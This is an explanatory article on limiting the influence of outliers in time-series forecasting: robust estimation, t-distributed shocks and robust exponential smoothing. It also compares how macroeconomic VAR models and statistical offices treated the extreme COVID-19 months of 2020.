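### Limiting the weight of extreme values

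An outlier search classifies each observation as either an outlier or not. If the critical value is 3.85, a residual of 3.8σ has its full effect on the model and one of 3.9σ has almost none. One more month of data can move an observation across that threshold and change the forecast abruptly.

Burman and Otto softened this cutoff by partially adjusting for outliers with test statistics between 2.5 and 3. At 2.75, for instance, they removed half of the estimated outlier. Robust estimation applies the same idea to every observation, reducing the influence of large residuals without first declaring them outliers.

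The table compares how strongly a residual pulls on the estimated level of a series under four approaches. Residuals are measured in units of the shocks' scale. The Huber method treats any residual beyond a limit, here 2, as if it were at the limit. If the shocks follow a t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom, the pull of a residual r is (ν + 1)r/(ν + r²).

| Residual | Least squares | Removal above 3.85 | Huber, limit of 2 | t distribution, ν = 5 |
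|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 0.57 |

Under the t distribution, an observation's influence on the fit is greatest at a residual of about 2.2 and then declines, so an extreme value has less influence than a moderately large one. Unlike removal, the method also keeps extreme values as evidence about the tails. It estimates the degrees of freedom from the data, and a forecaster can use the same distribution to calculate wider 99 per cent intervals.

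#### Heavy-tailed shocks in practice

Aston tested a method he had developed with Siem Jan Koopman. It splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and an irregular component with a t distribution. He applied it to monthly data on American car sales and the manufacture of equipment for moving goods from February 1992 to December 2004. He chose these series because both seemed to contain additive outliers.

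Aston fitted each model with and without the data for 2004 and measured how much the extra year changed the seasonal estimates for earlier years.

| Series | Average change, normal model with outlier search | Average change, t distribution | Estimated degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car sales | 0.063 | 0.038 | 5.1 |
| Handling equipment | 0.065 | 0.027 | 7.4 |

The t distribution made the estimates more stable in both series. For car sales, this was mainly because the search found a different number of outliers once the 2004 data were added, which changed the whole seasonal pattern. The t model involves no such search, so its estimates changed gradually.

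The t distribution also fitted car sales clearly better. For handling equipment, it improved the fit just enough to lower the AIC but not the BIC, which penalizes the extra parameter more. Aston did not compare forecast errors. Stable seasonal estimates help a statistical agency that publishes revisions, but they don't guarantee better forecasts, because estimates can also be stable when a model responds slowly to new data.

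The likelihood of an ARIMA model is harder to calculate when the shocks are not normal. The usual formulas assume normal shocks, so Aston had to approximate the likelihood by simulation.

#### Robust exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing is a simpler method that many businesses use, and it is easy to make robust. The ordinary version moves the forecast a fixed share α of the way towards each new observation:

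new forecast = old forecast + α × (observation − old forecast)

Sarah Gelper, Roland Fried and Christophe Croux published a robust version of exponential smoothing in 2010. Before each update, it limits the forecast error to twice its estimated standard deviation. It estimates that standard deviation and chooses the smoothing parameter α using methods that resist outliers. In their simulations, the method forecast well with and without outliers, and when the shocks had heavy tails.

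The limit does little harm in a clean series because fewer than 5 per cent of normally distributed shocks exceed two standard deviations. Its main drawback is a slow response to level shifts. Suppose the forecast is 10, α is 0.3, the standard deviation is fixed at 1 and the next observation is 18. The table shows the forecasts if the series then returns to 10 and if it stays at 18.

| Observations from the event onward | Outlier: ordinary | Outlier: robust | Level shift: ordinary | Level shift: robust |
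|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 14.1 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 15.3 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 17.1 | 13.6 |

After an outlier, the robust forecast is 0.6 too high, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary one. After a level shift, the robust forecast is still 4.4 too low at the sixth observation, when the ordinary forecast has almost caught up. The full method does somewhat better because its estimated standard deviation rises when large errors continue, which raises the limit.

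A forecaster can reduce the delay by watching for several large errors in a row with the same sign. Three errors of about 8, 7.4 and 6.8, as in the last column, are very unlikely to be separate outliers. The forecaster can then restart the smoothing at the new level, or add a step variable if the model allows one.

Forecasters can also limit the influence of unusual periods by giving them less weight when fitting the model. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar see this as a promising compromise, since a weight of zero is the same as marking the data as missing and a weight of one keeps them unchanged. They had not used it in their own consulting work because most forecasting software doesn't accept weights. Averaging the forecasts from a model that keeps the unusual data and one that drops them has a similar effect and needs no special software. However, if one model predicts a continued disruption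 and the other a return to normal, the average may match neither outcome.

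## The pandemic as a test of the two positions

In April 2020 American unemployment jumped by about 10 percentage points to 14.7 per cent, roughly a hundred times its typical monthly change. Payroll employment fell by about 15 per cent that month. Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility* that this was nearly 16 times the largest earlier monthly fall. In *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2020) estimate that shocks to seven monthly series, measured against their usual standard deviation, were about 17 times their normal size in March, 70 times in April and 20 times in May.

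Forecasters didn't need a search to find the pandemic's extreme values, but they all had to decide what to do with them. Most economic forecasters use a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts several series at once from the past values of all of them. In Lenza and Primiceri's sample of 365 usable months, three shocks of 17, 70 and 20 standard deviations would raise the estimated standard deviation from 1 to about 4, even if the coefficients stayed the same, and prediction intervals would be about four times too wide.

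The coefficients changed. When Carriero and colleagues fitted a VAR with constant variance to data up to April 2020, it predicted that payrolls would shrink by another 11 per cent in May, but they rose.

### Leaving the extreme months out

In *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, Schorfheide and Song (2021) used a model they had published in 2015 without changing its specification. The model combines eight monthly and three quarterly US series starting in 1964. They ended the estimation sample in January 2020 and published new forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. For later use, they recommend excluding only March to June 2020 from the sample.

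The model is in state-space form, so dropping a month is easy. Its measurement equation is

yₜ = MₜΛzₜ

where zₜ holds the monthly values of all the series and their recent past, Λ averages months into quarters where necessary, and Mₜ selects the figures available in month t. To drop a month from the estimation, the analyst leaves Mₜ empty, and the Kalman filter treats that month's figures as missing.

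In 2020 the cut affected only the estimates of the coefficients and the variance. The forecasts still started from the latest figures, which amounts to treating the collapse as an innovational outlier.

| Forecast made at the end of | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | GDP falls 2.8% in the second quarter, and unemployment averages 5.2% | GDP fell 9.4%, and unemployment averaged 13.1% |
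| May 2020 | GDP stays 15 to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13% | By mid-2021 GDP was back at its late-2019 level and unemployment was below 6% |
| July 2020 | GDP returns to its late-2019 level in the second half of 2021 | Accurate over a one-year horizon |

In April the model had hardly any data on the collapse. In May it had the April figures and projected that their effects would last as long as those of earlier shocks. Including the extreme months in the estimation made the May forecast worse, putting GDP at the end of 2020 more than 40 per cent below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20 per cent when the estimation sample ended in January.

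From July 2020 the forecasts were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs. Schorfheide and Song judged this from charts, because seventeen months of forecasts are too few for summary statistics. However, unemployment fell below the 90 per cent interval of the July forecast, and neither the model nor the survey predicted the rise in inflation in 2021.

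Schorfheide and Song conclude that leaving a few months out of the estimation works remarkably well, but their evidence on point forecasts doesn't support so strong a conclusion. By January 2021, the median forecasts were almost the same with or without the extreme months in the estimation. The improvement in July probably came more from the starting data, which by then included part of the rebound. Omitting the months clearly changed the width of the intervals, which were widest with the full sample and narrowest with the sample that stopped in January 2020.

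### Letting the variance jump and decay

Lenza and Primiceri keep every month but multiply the shocks by a factor sₜ:

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ is the list of series and εₜ has a constant variance. The factor is 1 until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own factor, which the model estimates. After May, the factor returns towards 1:

s = 1 + (s_May − 1)ρʲ

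where j is the number of months since May and ρ is the share of the excess that survives each month.

Dividing the equation by sₜ turns it back into an ordinary VAR with constant variance, so the estimation becomes a weighted regression in which each month has a weight of 1/sₜ². With factors of 17, 70 and 20, the three months together have less than a hundredth of the weight of one ordinary month. That is why Lenza and Primiceri estimated almost the same dynamics as they did from a sample ending in February 2020. They accept that dropping the months may be good enough for estimating coefficients.

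Lenza and Primiceri object to forecasting with a model estimated without the pandemic months. Such a model assumes that next month's shocks will be of ordinary size, which was hard to believe in the summer of 2020. They forecast consumption, employment and prices on the assumption that unemployment would follow the consensus forecast, and judged the intervals for consumption too narrow when the pandemic months were left out of the estimation.

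The weak part of the method is the decay. With data only up to May 2020, Lenza and Primiceri could not estimate ρ, so they assumed that the excess would shrink by about 20 per cent a month. Starting from 20, the factor would then be about 5 in December 2020 and 2.3 in May 2021. When Schorfheide and Song tried the method in their own model with data into 2021, the estimated decay was too slow for what actually happened. The point forecasts were similar to their own, but the intervals were much wider, and Schorfheide and Song considered those for GDP unreasonable.

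European data show the same difficulty. *Measuring the Euro Area Output Gap* (2025) estimates a separate factor for each quarter. The factor rose sharply in the first half of 2020 and again in early 2021, when the virus returned. A smooth decay cannot reproduce that second rise. When the study imposed a smooth decay, it estimated ρ at about 0.98. If that is a quarterly rate, the excess would take more than eight years to halve.

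Lenza and Primiceri softened their main claim when they published *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* in a journal in 2022. The 2020 abstract says that disregarding the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", while the 2022 abstract says that it "may underestimate uncertainty". The softer claim fits the evidence better, because Schorfheide and Song's narrower intervals missed the fall in unemployment but were wide enough in most other cases.

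### Treating single months as outliers

Both methods so far depend on the analyst knowing when the disruption began. Carriero and colleagues wanted a model that could also recognise outliers nobody had announced. They start from stochastic volatility, which lets the variance of the shocks drift over time. For a single series, the shock is

vₜ = √λₜ εₜ, with log λₜ = log λₜ₋₁ + eₜ

The logarithm of the variance follows a random walk, so the model forecasts that any rise in volatility will last. A single extreme month therefore raises the forecast volatility for many months afterward, which is the variance counterpart of mistaking an additive outlier for a level shift.

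Their remedy is a second multiplier, oₜ, which has no memory:

vₜ = oₜ√λₜ εₜ

The value of oₜ is drawn independently each month. It is usually 1, but with a small probability p it falls between 2 and 20. The version they recommend also gives the shocks a t distribution, which allows for more frequent but smaller outliers.

The models were fitted to 16 monthly American series starting in 1959. For payroll growth, the estimated standard deviation of the shocks under plain stochastic volatility was near 60 percentage points (at an annual rate) in April 2020 and still near 20 in September. Under the recommended model it was about 90 in April, but most of that came from a temporary outlier. The lasting part never rose above about 12, so this model's forecasts for later months had much narrower intervals than those from plain stochastic volatility.

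The outlier multiplier, oₜ, still allows for another disaster. In the version without the t distribution, the estimated probability of a large outlier in payrolls is about 1.1 per cent a month. The average of oₜ² during an outlier is about 150, so allowing for one multiplies next month's expected variance by about 2.6. A 95 per cent interval hardly changes, because nearly all the extra variance is in the far tails.

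Carriero and colleagues also tested a version that treats extreme values as missing. It flags any value more than five interquartile ranges from the median of its series (the interquartile range spans the middle half of the data). Unlike Schorfheide and Song's forecasts, this version also replaces a flagged value at the forecast origin, and so treats it as an additive outlier. It never flags unemployment, because the rule is applied to its level, and even 14.7 per cent is within five interquartile ranges of the median.

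The table compares the models by the sum of the log probability densities that each assigned to the next month's figures. The totals are relative to plain stochastic volatility, so a positive number means a better fit than that model.

| Period | Outlier model | Outlier model with t distribution | Extreme values missing | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 2007 | −10 | −42 | −7 | −385 |
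| 2008 to 2014 | 30 | 22 | −56 | −236 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | 233 | 225 | −740 | −8,167 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 only | −1 | 3 | −66 | −618 |

The heavy penalty for the missing-data version supports Lenza and Primiceri's complaint. The paper's text puts the penalty at about −950 and its table at −740, but even −740 is a large penalty. A model that discards every extreme value gives almost no probability to another, so it is badly wrong when one occurs.

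Nearly all of the outlier models' advantage in the pandemic year comes from March to June 2020, so it is narrower than the totals suggest. From July onward they fit no better than plain stochastic volatility. They also had some benefit of hindsight. According to *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023), a review of these models, their multiplier is capped at 20 because the first pandemic figures were so extreme.

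A test on older data is therefore more persuasive. The recommended model's point forecasts made between 1975 and 2017 were about as accurate as those from plain stochastic volatility, but its forecasts of the whole range of outcomes were up to 15 per cent better two years ahead. The gain was largest for personal income, the series with the most outliers.

### Where the methods agree

All three teams keep the extreme months from shaping the coefficients, and their point forecasts are usually similar. They differ in how much uncertainty they project into the future.

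| Method | Influence of extreme months on the coefficients | Starting point of the forecast | Size of future shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schorfheide and Song | None | Actual figures | Ordinary |
| Lenza and Primiceri | Almost none | Actual figures | Raised, then fading |
| Carriero and colleagues, outlier model | Small | Actual figures | Near ordinary, with a small chance of a new outlier |
| Carriero and colleagues, missing values | None for flagged values | Estimates in place of flagged values | Near ordinary |

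Forecasters can also discount the pandemic months partially instead of fully keeping or removing them. *Pandemic Priors* gives each pandemic month its own pulse variable and limits how large the pulse is likely to be. In the simplest case, if the pulse's prior variance is κ times the variance of an ordinary shock, the pulse absorbs κ/(1 + κ) of the surprise. With κ = 9, a tenth of the surprise still influences the model. A very large κ amounts to omitting the month, as Schorfheide and Song do, and κ = 0 treats it as ordinary data. In the paper's empirical exercise, the best setting discounted most but not all of the pandemic signal.

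*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* (2021) treats the pandemic as a new health shock on top of the usual economic ones, instead of assuming that the usual shocks became larger. A VAR with n series can recover only n shocks, so without a variable for the pandemic it mixes the health shock with the economic ones. According to Carriero and colleagues' summary, when the model includes such a variable, the economy's responses to other shocks look similar before and after 2020. Of all these methods, this one is the hardest to forecast with, because the forecaster would also need to predict the pandemic variable.

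### What statistical offices did

Statistical offices had a related problem, because the collapse could distort the seasonal patterns that their programs estimate.

On 26 March 2020, before most of the affected figures existed, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, issued its *Guidance on time series treatment in the context of the COVID-19 crisis*. It told national offices to model the first crisis observation at least as an additive outlier, because an office can't yet tell which type of outlier the last observation in a series is. As later figures arrived, the offices were to compare three versions of the model, then keep the additive outlier or replace it with a temporary change or a level shift. An office that already expected a lasting effect could model a level shift from the start.

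Eurostat preferred that offices combine statistical tests with knowledge of the economy, but it accepted purely automatic outlier detection. It advised against assigning the pandemic drop to the seasonal component. It also thought the standard outlier shapes might not be enough, for instance if the second quarter was worse than the first before a recovery began.

Reclassifying an additive outlier as a level shift usually changes the published trend far more than the seasonally adjusted figures. Suppose an index with no seasonal pattern stands at 100 and drops to 80 in April. The seasonally adjusted figure for April is 80 under either classification, because programs remove outliers only while they estimate the seasonal pattern and put them back afterwards. But programs normally assign an additive outlier to the irregular component and a level shift to the trend, so the April trend is about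 100 with an additive outlier and 80 with a level shift. If May and June are also 80 and the statistical office switches to a level shift, it revises the April trend down by about 20 points and leaves the adjusted figure unchanged. In a seasonal series the adjusted figures would change too, though usually by much less. Eurostat advised offices to warn users that significant revisions could continue for many quarters.

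New Zealand's experience shows why statistical offices could not rely on the programs' automatic results. *Update On COVID-19 And Seasonal Adjustment*, a Stats NZ release carried by the news site Scoop, reports that X-13 had assigned too much of the unusual June 2020 quarter to the seasonal and trend components. Without correction, this would have caused large revisions to earlier years. Stats NZ entered additive outliers for the affected series, which moved the disruption into the irregular component.

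The choice of program seems to have mattered less. *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment* compares X-13 with a newer method called CAMPLET on Dutch GDP and household consumption, and finds generally small differences between the adjusted figures.

### Evaluations up to 2026

Hartwig (2022), in *Bayesian VARs and prior calibration in times of COVID-19*, compared several VARs and, much as Carriero and colleagues did, preferred one that treats the pandemic as a rare event instead of a lasting rise in volatility. Hartwig also found that the choice between outlier-resistant models matters less for forecasting when the VAR includes many series.

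The longest record comes from Shang, Wang and Woźniak (2026), who compare 19 models in *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions*. The models forecast ten quarterly American series, starting from the last quarter of 2020 and using data up to the third quarter of 2025. The table shows five of the models, with scores based on the logarithm of the density each model gave to the outcome. Scores closer to zero are better, and comparisons are fairest between models of the same family.

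| Family | Shocks | Score, one quarter ahead | Score, one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenza and Primiceri's | Normal, constant variance | −15.94 | −17.80 |
| Lenza and Primiceri's | Normal, pandemic jump and decay | −16.19 | −18.76 |
| Structural | Normal, constant variance | −15.08 | −18.23 |
| Structural | t distribution, constant variance | −14.11 | −17.21 |
| Structural | Normal, stochastic volatility | −13.08 | −16.99 |

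The pandemic-specific variance did slightly worse than no correction one quarter ahead and clearly worse one year ahead. Its point forecasts were as accurate as those with no correction at one quarter and about 6 per cent less accurate at one year. Among structural models, which represent the separate shocks behind the series, a t distribution and a changing variance each improved on constant variance at both horizons.

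These results are evidence against building a model around one known episode, but they don't settle the dispute. The test covers only 19 forecasts one quarter ahead and 16 one year ahead, all from the same recovery. The first forecast comes after the worst quarters, so the test gives little evidence of how the methods perform during a collapse. It also doesn't include Schorfheide and Song's approach of omitting observations or the outlier model of Carriero and colleagues.

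Many later studies leave the pandemic out of the test, which is different from leaving it out of the estimation. *MACROCAST* (2026) excludes it when measuring accuracy. *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Large Language Models* (2024) skips forecasts made between March and June 2020 for simplicity, citing Schorfheide and Song. Such tests give a fair picture of accuracy in ordinary times, but they can't show which method handles the extreme months best.

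Sometimes it makes little difference whether the pandemic months are kept or dropped. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) tests language models on estimating current economic figures. Dropping March to December 2020 removed 120 of the 2,163 events used for scoring and barely changed the results. The scoring already used the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large errors.

*Large datasets for the Euro Area and its member countries* (2024) provides code that lets users either keep the real-economy figures for 2020 and 2021 as they are, or treat them as missing and estimate them from prices and financial series. In the rest of the sample, the code removes any value more than ten interquartile ranges from the median. It doesn't apply that rule to the pandemic because the shock hit most series at once, and deleting those values could discard useful information about the economy.

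### Which series came back

American unemployment behaved like a temporary change that decayed slowly. It rose from 3.5 per cent in February 2020 to 14.7 per cent in April, was just under 6 per cent about a year later, and returned to 3.5 per cent in the summer of 2022. Over the first year, roughly 90 per cent of the excess remained from each month to the next. At the conventional rate of 70 per cent, unemployment would have been within 0.2 points of its old level after a year.

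GDP was back at its late-2019 level by mid-2021, but with normal growth of, say, 2 per cent a year, it would have been 3 per cent above that level. Part of the loss therefore remained relative to the growth path, and a forecaster had to decide whether the series was returning to its earlier level or to that path.

Early judgements about whether a change is permanent can easily be wrong, as new claims for unemployment benefit show. *COVID19 and Seasonal Adjustment* concluded that the crisis had caused a structural increase in weekly claims. By the spring of 2022, claims were back near 200,000 a week, about as low as before the pandemic. An analyst who had modelled the 2020 increase as a level shift would have needed a second shift to cancel it.

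In late 2020, Schorfheide and Song's model and the professional forecasters both expected consumer price inflation of around 2 per cent throughout 2021. Inflation rose well above that, and when it later slowed, prices stayed at their new, higher level. None of the methods for handling the extreme months of 2020 would have helped much, because the largest change in prices came later.
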